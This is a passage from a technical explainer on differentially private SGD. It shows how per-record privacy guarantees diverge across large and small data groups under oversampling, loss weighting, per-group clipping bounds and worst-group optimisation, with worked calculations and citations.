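# Unequal Privacy Guarantees Across Groups in Differentially Private SGD

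## What DP-SGD promises, and to whom

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, on sensitive data. Ordinary training can leave traces of individual people in the finished model. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks that detect whether a person's data was used to train a model, infer private attributes from the model, or reconstruct parts of the training data. DP-SGD limits how much any one item can change the model during training and adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. A number, ε (epsilon), caps how much anyone could learn about a single item from the finished model. Smaller values mean stronger protection, and developers usually report one value for the whole dataset.

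With the standard algorithm, that one value holds equally for everyone in the data, but this stops being true under some of the changes developers make to help small groups. We can see why with a dataset of 60,000 records, where a record is one training example, such as a photograph with its label. Group A has 54,000 records and group B has 6,000. The groups could be image classes or demographic categories, as long as they don't overlap.

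### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, for instance a complete training run that takes in a dataset and puts out a model. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning (for now) that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own randomness, not from any assumption about the data. The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so ε limits how much rarer a common result can become when a given record is removed.

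With δ = 0, seeing the output can shift an observer's odds between D and D′ by a factor of at most e^ε (Mironov, 2017, *Rényi Differential Privacy*). If the observer starts out believing there is a 1% chance that a particular record was in the training data, no output can raise that belief above 2.7% at ε = 1, where the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the belief could rise to 97%. An observer who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*). This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

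By that measure, ε = 8 protects almost nothing. Yet Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call values below ten reasonable and reserve "strong" for those below one. Part of the discrepancy arises because DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs at once, and every pair limits what an attacker can do. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculate that at δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of records outside the data can correctly flag at most about 2% of the records in it when ε = 1, and about 26% when ε = 8. For an image classifier with ε = 8, the full curve limits an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate to flagging 61% of the records in the data, while the single pair would allow 99.95%, so the protection at ε = 8 is weak but still meaningful.

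The slack term δ covers outcomes where the ε limit fails. Mironov distinguishes between failures where the limit may loosen by degrees and those where, with probability δ, the secret may be revealed completely. If each of N records faced the second kind, the expected number of exposed records would be δN, so *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual advice to set δ far below 1/N. For the 60,000 records, δ = 0.00001 is only a little below 1/60,000, a thinner margin than the advice calls for. This is easier to accept because the normally distributed noise in DP-SGD does not fail in the catastrophic way.

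### Two kinds of neighbour

Two datasets can "differ in one record" in more than one way. Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under the replacement relation, the datasets are the same size, and replacing one record in the first with an arbitrary different record gives the second.

The choice between add-or-remove and replacement changes the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can alter the sum to which the algorithm adds noise. Ponomareva and colleagues' 2023 guide illustrates this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the total by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. A replacement guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε, so comparing two published values requires knowing which relation each one uses. *Deep Learning with Differential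 Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which made DP-SGD practical for neural networks, uses add-or-remove.

Groups complicate the guarantee because a replacement record might come from a different group. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) permit replacement only within a group, and note that this protects a record's features and label but not its group membership. That is a serious omission if the group is, for example, a diagnosis.

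### One step of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which often number in the millions. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each record, and the gradient of the loss is a vector that points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly picks a small random batch of records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

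DP-SGD alters the procedure so that no single record can have much effect. For the 60,000 records, suppose that the developer chooses an expected batch size of 512, a noise multiplier σ of 2 and T = 5,000 steps. Each step then runs like this:

1. Admit every record to the batch independently, with the same probability q = 512/60,000, or about 0.0085.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
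3. Clip each one: replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the clipping bound. Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add to each coordinate of the sum a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC, here 2C.
6. Divide by 512, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

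DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately. Abadi and colleagues remark that in ordinary training it is usually enough to clip after averaging, but then a single very large gradient could still dominate the average. With per-record clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is on the scale of 2C.

Group A has far more influence on what the model learns, because an average batch contains about 461 records from group A and 51 from group B. But any particular record, from either group, enters about 43 of the 5,000 batches.

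(A practical caveat about step 1: Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that many implementations shuffle the data instead of drawing each record independently. The standard analysis assumes independent draws, so it does not quite match those implementations.)

### Adding up 5,000 steps

Each step of DP-SGD reveals a little about the training data, and a procedure called an accountant tracks the total privacy loss. It computes ε for a chosen δ from the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps.

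Adding up (ε, δ) pairs directly gives loose totals, so accountants often work in a different currency. Mironov's Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, compares the output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets by their Rényi divergence of order α, where α is a number greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is large wherever an output x points strongly to one dataset over the other, and a higher order α puts more weight on those revealing outputs. An algorithm satisfies (α, ρ)-RDP if the divergence never exceeds ρ for any pair of neighbours. (Mironov writes ε for ρ, but a separate letter avoids confusion.)

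The attraction of RDP is that its costs simply add. If one step costs ρ₁ at order α and the next costs ρ₂ at the same order, the two together cost at most ρ₁ + ρ₂, even when the second step depends on the result of the first. Training has exactly this form, since each gradient depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced. At the end, Mironov converts the total back: an algorithm with (α, ρ)-RDP also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

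ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The accountant tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε.

If every record took part in every step, the privacy loss from one noisy sum would be α/(2σ²), which is 1.875 at α = 15 and σ = 2, and the total over 5,000 steps would exceed 9,000. Sampling greatly reduces this loss, because a record that stays out of a batch cannot affect that step, and an observer does not know which batches it entered. With q = 0.0085, the loss per step at the same order falls to about 0.00016, more than ten thousand times smaller. Over 5,000 steps, that adds up to 0.80. The conversion term, ln(100,000)/14, adds 0.82, for an ε of about 1.6. Boenisch and colleagues use a tighter conversion formula, which lowers ε to about 1.36 without any change to the training.

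### Why group size drops out

Yu and colleagues' analysis of a single step helps show whose ε that 1.6 is. They compare what an observer would see with and without a given record. Let v be the sum of the other records' clipped gradients, and let g now stand for the given record's clipped gradient. Without the record, the noisy sum follows a normal distribution centred on v. With it, the centre is v + g with probability q and v otherwise. For a given amount of noise, the divergence between these two cases depends only on q and the length of g.

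The guarantee has to hold for every dataset and every possible training run, so the accountant uses the maximum gradient length that clipping allows, C, for every record at every step, even when g is shorter. The sampling rate, the noise and C are the same for all records, and the group sizes, 54,000 and 6,000, don't enter the calculation. A record in group B therefore gets the same ε as a record in group A.

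The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of a person's group, although the common description of differential privacy as hiding in a crowd may suggest that it does. The analysis relies on noise to mask each person's contribution, not on other people's gradients, and the noise has the same standard deviation whether the batch contains 51 similar records or none. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an attacker who controls all the rest of the training data. The size of the whole dataset does matter, because it sets q.

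### A guarantee, a realised loss and a measured leak

The literature uses "privacy" for at least three different quantities, and readers can easily mistake "the same guarantee" for "the same privacy".

A guarantee is an upper limit on privacy loss that the developer can calculate before training starts. The only thing the developer needs to know about the data is the number of examples, and the limit holds for every possible training run.

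The realised privacy loss describes a single completed run. Yu and colleagues compute it by fixing the sequence of models that the run produced and using the size of each record's actual gradients instead of the maximum C. Most records lost less privacy than the guarantee allows, and some groups lost more on average than others. These results don't guarantee the same losses in another run, because a record might produce larger gradients with a different random seed or different records in the rest of the data.

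Measured leakage is what an actual attack achieves, usually a membership inference attack. The attacker has a trained model and a candidate record, and tries to decide whether the record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training data better than new data, so in a simple version the attacker guesses that the record was a member if the model's loss on it is unusually low.

A successful attack proves a lower bound on ε, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that even an attack that never errs in 500 trials can establish, with 99% confidence, only that ε is at least 4.54. So an attack may succeed more often on group B than on group A without contradicting a guarantee that covers both, as long as both results stay within the limit that guarantee sets.

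### Group privacy is something else

In differential privacy, "group privacy" already means the protection that remains when several records change at once, whether or not they belong to the same class or demographic category. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues give the rule that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k records. In their example, a user contributes 20 records to a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, so for that user's data as a whole, ε is 40 and δ is about 0.000005. For all 6,000 records of group B, the bound is too large to be meaningful. This is not a flaw, because differential privacy is not supposed to hide what is true of a whole group. A model that hid it could learn nothing about the group.

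A group-wise guarantee, by contrast, still concerns one record at a time. Boenisch and colleagues obtain such guarantees by restricting which record may differ between neighbouring datasets. Group B has guarantee (ε_B, δ) if the defining inequality holds, with ε_B in place of ε, for every pair of datasets that differ in a single record from B. The guarantee for A is the same statement about records in A. Boenisch and colleagues also prove that the whole algorithm satisfies ordinary differential privacy with the largest of the group ε values. So if the groups have different guarantees, the accurate single figure is the ε of the worst-protected group.

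### What can pull the guarantees apart

Standard DP-SGD gives groups A and B the same guarantee (ε_A = ε_B) because it samples, clips and weights every record in the same way. Gradients that stay below the clipping bound lower the realised privacy loss of some records but do not change the guarantee.

The guarantee covers one record, but a person may own several. In their guide to synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues explain that if each email in a collection counts as one record, the guarantee does not protect a secret that appears in several emails. If records are repeated more often in one group, perhaps because a developer copied them to balance the data, that group's members have less protection than the per-record ε suggests.

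With separate clipping bounds, records from a group with a larger bound can change the gradient sum more than records from other groups, under the same noise. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a version of DP-SGD that sets a bound for each group and uses the largest as the sensitivity for all. The resulting privacy guarantee holds for everyone, but it overstates the privacy loss for groups with smaller bounds.

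Loss weights make mistakes on some groups count for more, and their effect on the privacy guarantee depends on whether they are applied before or after clipping. If the weight multiplies a gradient before clipping, the bound C still applies, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the guarantee of DP-SGD still holds in full. A weight above 1 applied after clipping can push the record's contribution above C.

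Sampling records at a low rate greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step, but a developer who wants half of every batch to come from group B must draw each of its records nine times as often as a record from A. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues analyse an earlier algorithm that draws each batch from a single group, and find that its privacy guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group.

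## Sampling small groups more often

Developers often sample small groups more heavily because private training has made their models worse for those groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD reduces accuracy mostly for small or difficult groups. In their most controlled test, they trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, these figures fell to 77% and 98%.

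The same pattern appeared in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and in a sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Size did not fully explain the pattern, because on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the private model did well on reptiles, a fairly small class.

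Clipping and noise together lowered accuracy on the 8s, which was 93% with either one alone. With both, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the common digits. The clipping bound was 1, so clipping removed more than 99% of a gradient of length 110 and about 91% of one of length 11. A random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and the noise was easily larger than what was left of their gradients.

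*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap under some combinations of training settings but not others. Choosing settings by testing the private model generally gave higher accuracy and more predictable gaps than reusing those that had worked best without privacy. Retuning is therefore worth trying first, but on one of the datasets, ACSEmployment, most settings still lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

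If retuning fails, a developer can give the small group more influence by weighting its losses more heavily or sampling its records more often. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that neither method fits directly into DP-SGD, because the sensitivity bounds stop being valid. For sampling, that depends on the implementation. Copying a record breaks the bound because several copies can land in the same batch. But if each record can enter a batch only once, and the developer clips its gradient as usual, it still changes the gradient sum by at most C. The higher sampling rate does increase the privacy loss at each step.

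### The cost of one step

A step's privacy loss depends on how much the distribution of the noisy gradient sum differs with and without a given record. The step samples that record with probability q, and when it does, the record's gradient shifts the centre of the normal distribution.

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduce this comparison to a problem in one dimension. The other records in the batch are themselves random, but the divergence can't exceed its value for the least favourable choice of them, so we can hold them fixed and move their sum to zero. The noise is the same in every direction, which means that only the direction of the record's gradient matters. A shorter gradient has the same effect as more noise, so the worst case is a gradient of length C. Measured in units of C, the two distributions to compare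 are

μ₀ = N(0, σ²) without the record, and

μ = (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) with it.

Mironov and colleagues also prove that the Rényi divergence of μ from μ₀ is at least as large as that of μ₀ from μ, so an accountant only needs to compute the first.

At order 2 the calculation takes a few lines. Let r(x) be the density of N(1, σ²) at x divided by the density of N(0, σ²). The ratio of μ to μ₀ is then 1 − q + q·r(x), and the divergence is the logarithm of the average of its square, with x drawn from μ₀. Under that distribution, r averages 1 and r² averages exp(1/σ²). Expanding the square gives

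(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + q²·exp(1/σ²) = 1 + q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1),

so the cost of one step at order 2 is

D₂ = ln(1 + q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

If q = 1, this is 1/σ², the value without sampling. For small q it is very close to q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1), so doubling the sampling rate roughly quadruples it. The terms proportional to q cancel because r averages exactly 1. The record makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and to first order these changes balance out.

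### Equal numbers from unequal groups

Suppose the developer of the two-group model keeps the expected batch size at 512 but wants 256 records from each group. The sampling rate must then be 256/54,000 for each record in group A and 256/6,000 for each record in group B. With σ = 2, exp(1/σ²) − 1 is about 0.284, and the privacy losses are as follows.

| | Sampling rate | Expected batches joined, out of 5,000 | Cost of one step at order 2 |
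|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, uniform sampling | 0.0085 | 43 | 0.000021 |
| Group A, balanced batches | 0.0047 | 24 | 0.0000064 |
| Group B, balanced batches | 0.0427 | 213 | 0.00052 |

Balanced sampling selects a record in B 9 times as often as a record in A, whatever the batch size, because A is 9 times as large. The privacy loss per step is 81 times as large for the record in B, the square of that ratio. Compared with uniform sampling, balancing raises the privacy loss per step by a factor of 25 for a record in B and lowers it by about 70% for a record in A.

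The q² scaling is only approximate at higher orders, where terms in q³ and beyond start to matter. At order 15, the gap between the groups is about 96-fold. The gap in ε for the whole run is closer to tenfold, because ε grows roughly with the square root of the accumulated privacy loss.

Developers can easily miss this. If they balance the batches but give the accountant the overall rate, 512/60,000, they will still get an ε of about 1.6, which is too high for group A and far too low for group B.

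### Reporting the highest rate

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, give a version of DP-SGD that accounts for unequal sampling correctly. They call it DP-IS-SGD, where IS stands for importance sampling. It admits a record z from group g to the batch with probability

p(z) = p̄ / (m · q_g),

where p̄ is the average sampling rate and m is the number of groups. In their notation, q_g is the group's share of the data, not its sampling rate. For the two-group example, p̄ is 0.0085, m is 2 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the same rates as in the table.

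Without privacy, oversampling a small group often does little for large neural networks, which can fit nearly all their training data and still do badly on new examples from the group. Kulynych and colleagues combine oversampling with differential privacy because privacy limits how differently a model can behave on training data and new data, so improvements on the small group's training records should carry over to new examples. They prove that the average gap between training data and new data, for accuracy or any other measure between 0 and 1, is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). That still allows a gap of 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2, so their experiments support the method more strongly than this bound does.

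The privacy proof follows a single record z₀ with sampling probability p₀. Let f(a) be the lowest rate of misses that an attacker could achieve, at a false-alarm rate of a, if z₀ were certain to take part in the step. Sampling changes the attacker's limit to

p₀ · f(a) + (1 − p₀)(1 − a),

because with probability 1 − p₀ the record isn't in the batch and the attacker can do no better than guess, which gives a miss rate of 1 − a. To get one guarantee that covers every record, Kulynych and colleagues then replace p₀ with p*, the highest sampling probability in the dataset. DP-IS-SGD therefore has the guarantee of ordinary DP-SGD run at rate p*.

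If the developer can report only one number, this is the right one. But the line before the substitution gives a limit for each record at its own rate, and therefore a guarantee for each group. In the two-group example, the developer would report the ε for a rate of 0.0427, and readers could not tell that 90% of the records had a sampling rate nine times lower and much stronger protection.

The proof also requires that p(z) depend only on the record itself. Group shares calculated from the training data violate this requirement, because removing one record from group B raises the sampling rate for the group's other records from 256/6,000 to 256/5,999. The change is tiny, but the proof does not cover it. Kulynych and colleagues assume that the developer knows the shares in advance, and note that private estimates could replace them.

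Tests of DP-IS-SGD on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, used four groups: blond men, blond women, and men and women with other hair colours. For ε between 2 and 12, the method narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with DP-SGD, while overall accuracy fell by about 8 points. Results on UTKFace, another set of face images, were similar.

The gap also narrowed on iNaturalist, but overall accuracy dropped sharply. Kulynych and colleagues think the likely cause is a very small minority group, which pushed p* up. In a separate comparison, they chose settings for the best accuracy on the worst-performing group. DP-IS-SGD reached 51.4% on iNaturalist, against 70.6% for non-private oversampling, but it did better on CelebA, with 86.0% against 82.4%.

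A high p* hurts because, to compare two methods at the same reported ε, the developer has to offset the higher sampling rate with more noise. By the formula for one step, bringing group B's order-2 privacy loss back down to 0.000021 in the two-group example takes a noise multiplier of about 9.4 instead of 2. An average batch now holds five times as many records from B, but the noise is 4.7 times as large, so B's gradients stand out from the noise hardly any more than before. Group A's gradients stand out much less, because its share of the batch has dropped from 461 records to 256 while the noise has grown. Group A also gets far more protection than the reported ε requires, with a privacy loss per step 1/81 of that under uniform sampling.

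So at a fixed ε for the small group, oversampling mostly works by reducing the majority's influence. According to Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, over a long training run with a fixed privacy budget, the most that a group can contribute to a step is proportional to its size, whatever its sampling rate. Oversampling can still be worthwhile when the majority has more signal than it needs, as seems to be the case on CelebA. With a tiny minority, the extra noise can harm everyone more than the better balance helps.

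### One group per batch

DP-IS-SGD fixes its sampling rates before training. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, let the rates respond to how well the model is doing, with the aim of making the highest loss of any group as low as possible. Their algorithm for fixed datasets keeps a weight for each group, starting with equal weights that sum to 1, and repeats four steps:

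1. Pick one group at random, using the weights as probabilities.
2. Draw a batch of records from that group alone.
3. Average their gradients, add normal noise and update the model.
4. Calculate the model's average loss on every group, add noise to each result, and raise the weights of the groups with high losses relative to the others.

At the end, the algorithm returns the average of the models from all the steps.

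Zhou and Bassily assume that all groups have the same number of records. With K records in p groups, their analysis sets the noise in proportion to p/K, the inverse of the group size. The size of the whole dataset gives no extra protection. They also prove that, for convex losses, the algorithm comes close to the best worst-group loss that any private method can guarantee on training data. In the hardest cases, the problem amounts to training privately on one group by itself, so that limit gets worse as groups shrink, and some of the penalty for small groups is unavoidable.

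Real groups rarely have equal sizes. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues adapted the algorithm to neural networks, adding gradient clipping and allowing for unequal groups, and redid the privacy analysis. In their guarantee, the sampling rate is the batch size divided by the size of the smallest group. Their CelebA groups range from 1,387 to 71,629 images, so a batch of 256 gives a rate of about 0.185. DP-SGD draws a batch of the same size from more than 162,000 images, so its rate is about 0.0016.

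To reach ε = 1 over 31,800 steps, DP-SGD needs a noise multiplier of 5.08, and the adapted algorithm needs 570. After averaging over 256 records, the adapted algorithm's noise has a standard deviation of 2.2C on every parameter, while the whole averaged gradient has a length of at most C. The adapted algorithm's accuracy on the worst group was 4.6%, compared with 16.7% for DP-SGD. But it did better than DP-SGD on a dataset for detecting fraudulent bank applications, despite a noise multiplier of at least 600. Its accuracy on the worst group there was 39.9%, compared with 0.9% for DP-SGD, which labelled almost every application as honest.

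Smaller batches reduce the noise multiplier by less than they reduce the sampling rate if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also tried batches of 36 on CelebA, which cut the sampling rate by a factor of seven. They kept the number of passes fixed, so the number of steps rose by the same factor, to 226,100. The privacy loss per step grows with the square of the sampling rate, but the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so the noise multiplier should fall by about the square root of seven. It fell from 570 to 214, almost exactly that factor.

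### How much of the noise is necessary

The noise multipliers of 570 and 5.08 differ by a factor of 112. Part of that gap comes from how often the algorithm uses the small group's records, and part comes from a cautious assumption in the proof.

A photograph from the smallest group enters a batch only if the algorithm picks its group and then picks the photograph. With the starting weight of 1/4, the chance of both is about 0.046, which is 29 times the rate under DP-SGD. If the weights never changed, the photograph would enter about 1,470 of the 31,800 batches, compared with 50 under DP-SGD. If the algorithm picked the smallest group every time, the photograph would enter about 5,870.

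The privacy guarantee assumes that the algorithm picks a record's group at every step. Zhou and Bassily note in their proof that the model update reveals nothing about a record when the algorithm picks a different group, but they still count the privacy loss as if it picked the record's group every time. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues do the same when they allow for unequal groups. They argue that the weights depend on the data and could take any value, so a guarantee has to cover the worst one.

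The order-2 formula gives an idea of how much this caution costs. Suppose that an observer can see which group each batch came from. This only helps the observer, so any limit on the privacy loss that holds here also holds when the choice is secret. If the algorithm picks the group with probability λ and then samples its records at rate γ, the cost of a step is

ln(1 + λγ²(exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

With λ fixed at 1/4, that is about a quarter of the privacy loss assumed in the guarantee. At such high noise levels the loss is roughly proportional to 1/σ², so half the noise, a multiplier of about 285, would be enough. If batches from different groups led to indistinguishable updates, the photograph would be as well hidden as one sampled independently at a rate of 0.046, and a multiplier of about 143 would be enough. A guarantee can't be based on this more favourable case, because updates from different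 groups may look quite different.

With equal weights, the worst-case assumption accounts for a factor of two in the noise, or four at most. The remaining factor of 28 to 56 reflects real exposure, because the algorithm would use those 1,387 photographs far more often than DP-SGD does.

The weights won't stay equal either, because the algorithm is designed to shift weight towards whichever group has the highest loss, and a small group is a likely candidate. As a small group's weight approaches 1, it becomes accurate to calculate its privacy loss as if it were picked at every step. A developer could cap the weights, which would allow a smaller privacy loss to be counted, but a cap of 1/2 would only bring the multiplier down to about 400 and would limit how far training could concentrate on the group that needs it. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead suggest a variant that draws smaller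 batches from smaller groups.

For the larger groups, the guarantee overstates the exposure whatever the weights are. Even if the algorithm picked the group of 71,629 images at every step, each image would have a sampling rate of only 0.0036, about 52 times lower than the rate used to compute the reported ε. Picking the smallest group more often also leaves fewer steps for the other groups, so the algorithm reveals less about them.

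## Loss weights, clipping bounds and group averages

Instead of changing the sampling, a developer can give each record from the small group more weight in a batch. Sampling rates then stay equal, and guarantees can differ only through sensitivity, the most that one record can change the gradient sum. Whether they differ depends on which the code applies first, the weight or the clipping.

### Weighting before clipping

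The usual way to favour a group is to multiply the loss on its records by a weight w_g, which multiplies their gradients by the same factor. Clipping comes afterwards, so no gradient is longer than C, whatever its weight. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to prove that DP-SGD with a weighted loss keeps its ordinary privacy guarantee. In the two-group example, ε stays at about 1.6 for everyone.

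The proof treats the weights as fixed, so the developer has to base them on public or noisy group counts, as with the sampling rates in DP-IS-SGD.

To give the two groups equal total influence, the developer needs a weight of 5 for group B and about 0.56 for group A, since 51 × 5 and 461 × 0.56 are both roughly 256. The loss-reweighting baseline of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues would start from these weights, but they warn that clipping may undo the reweighting. A weight of 5 has its full effect on a gradient no longer than C/5, part of its effect on one between C/5 and C, and no effect on one already longer than C.

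Small groups are likely to have long gradients. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, the average gradient for the rare 8s was 110 times as long as the clipping bound. Multiplying a gradient of that length by a weight of 5 would not change the vector that clipping returns. Reducing the majority's weight to 0.56 wouldn't have helped either, because the average gradient for the common digits was 11 times as long as the bound. The developer could raise the bound C until the weights take effect, but the noise would grow in proportion.

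Rosenblatt and colleagues found that loss weights improved a private logistic regression's performance, on average, on metrics suited to imbalanced data. A weighted neural network trained with DP-SGD did poorly, although the same kind of network did well without privacy. This may be partly because clipping cancelled the weights, but noise could also explain it.

### Weighting after clipping

A weight that multiplies the gradient after clipping always has its full effect, but it also raises the group's sensitivity to w_g·C. The noise still has standard deviation σC, so the group's effective noise multiplier is σ/w_g. For group B, with a weight of 5 and σ = 2, the effective multiplier falls to 0.4.

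Mironov and colleagues use the same rescaling for gradients shorter than the bound. With it, the one-step cost at order 2 becomes

ln(1 + q²(exp(w_g²/σ²) − 1)).

We can now compare two ways of giving group B more influence than it has under uniform sampling. The developer can multiply its sampling rate or multiply its clipped gradients. With σ = 2 and q for the uniform rate, the approximate costs for a record in B are:

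| Influence of group B | Through sampling | Through a weight after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.28q² | 0.28q² |
| Doubled | 1.1q² | 1.7q² |
| Tripled | 2.6q² | 8.5q² |
| Five times | 7.1q² | 517q² |

Both methods give B the same expected contribution to the gradient sum, but at a factor of five the weight costs 73 times as much privacy as the sampling. (This is the cost of one step at one order. The gap in ε over the whole run is smaller, because the accountant can choose a more favourable order.)

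The difference comes from how easily the record can be detected in a single step. An unweighted record moves the sum by at most C, which is half a standard deviation of the noise. If the noisy sum equals the mean it would have after that maximum shift, the result is only 1.13 times as likely with the record in the batch as without it. A weight of 5 raises the maximum shift to 2.5 standard deviations and the corresponding ratio to exp(25/8), or about 23. The order-2 Rényi divergence is computed from the average square of this ratio, which gives the most revealing outputs heavy weight and grows as exp(w_g²/σ²). Sampling the record five times as often includes it in more steps, but doesn't make it easier to detect in each of them.

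Without sampling (q = 1), the exponential disappears and the formula reduces to w_g²/σ², so a record with weight 5 has exactly 25 times the privacy loss of a record with weight 1. Sampling at a rate of 0.0085 reduces the privacy loss by a factor of about 12,000 for an unweighted record but only about 170 for a record with weight 5, because uncertainty about whether a record was in the batch protects it much less when its presence is easy to detect.

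With enough noise, weighting and more frequent sampling lead to nearly the same privacy loss. At σ = 10, a weight of 5 moves the sum by only half a standard deviation of the noise, and the privacy loss is 13% higher than with fivefold sampling.

A weight below 1 applied after clipping strengthens a record's protection. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses weights to give stronger protection to unusual records that attacks expose more often.

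### Adding noise to match the largest weight

The developer can restore group B's guarantee by scaling the noise to the largest weight. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) uses a method of this kind, called Naïve, as a baseline. In each batch, Naïve counts the records from each group and adds noise to the counts. After clipping, it weights each group's gradients in inverse proportion to the group's noisy count.

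In an average batch of the two-group example, the weights are again about 5 and 0.56. The sensitivity for the whole dataset is therefore 5C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10C instead of 2C. Group B's noise multiplier is again 2, and group A's is 10/0.56, or about 18.

But B's gradients are no easier to distinguish from the noise than they were without weights, because both have grown fivefold. A's signal-to-noise ratio is nine times smaller. Dividing everything by 5, which a higher learning rate can make up for, leaves B with a weight of 1, A with a weight of 1/9, and the noise at its original 2C. As with oversampling at a fixed ε, the method works mainly by reducing the majority's influence.

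### A clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues used Naïve for comparison because they doubted that group size was the whole problem. On Adult, a set of census records from 30,527 men and 14,695 women, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for men and 2.8 for women. On a Dutch census dataset with almost equal numbers of men and women, accuracy fell by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. Men had longer gradients in both datasets. A later theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), finds that clipping hurts learning more in groups with long gradients and that error falls as a group's share of the data rises.

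Their main method, DPSGD-F, therefore sets the clipping bounds by gradient length. In each batch it starts from a base bound C₀ and counts how many gradients in each group are longer than that, adding noise to the counts. If f_g is the resulting fraction for group g and f is the fraction for the whole batch, the group's bound is

C_g = C₀(1 + f_g/f).

Suppose that 90% of group B's gradients and 30% of group A's exceed C₀, and that 36% of the whole batch's do. The clipping bounds are then 3.5C₀ for B and 1.83C₀ for A. DPSGD-F scales the noise to the larger bound, so with σ = 2 the noise has a standard deviation of 7C₀. The noise multiplier is therefore 2 for B and about 3.8 for A, which makes A's order-2 privacy loss a quarter of B's.

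Even with the larger bound, B's guarantee is no weaker than DP-SGD's at the same noise multiplier, and A's is stronger than B's. Xu and colleagues give A's ε as C_A/C_B times B's, or 52% of B's here. That ratio holds for a single release with Laplace noise, which is the case they analyze. Over thousands of sampled steps, A's ε has to be computed with the accountant, using A's own noise multiplier.

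A's extra protection is also hard to call a guarantee. The clipping bounds depend on gradients that are unknown before training, and either group could have the larger bound at any step. Before training, the developer can therefore promise both groups only the ε for the largest bound. Later methods avoid this problem by choosing the bounds to match privacy budgets fixed in advance.

Xu and colleagues aimed to make private training reduce accuracy by the same amount for every group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues object that methods of this type, including a 2021 version of this work, address only the unfairness that DP-SGD adds. If ordinary training already produces a model that is less accurate for one group, reducing accuracy equally for all groups leaves that gap in place.

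### Weights that cancel the sampling rate

Statisticians often sample informative records with higher probability and weight each sampled record by the inverse of its sampling probability, so that the weighted sum is right on average. *Personalized Privacy Amplification via Importance Sampling* (Fay, Mair and Sjölund, 2023) shows that, with these weights, sampling a record less often can increase its exposure, whereas it usually reduces it.

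Suppose that an algorithm's privacy loss for a record is ε(w) when the record takes part with weight w. If the record takes part with probability p and has weight 1/p, its loss is

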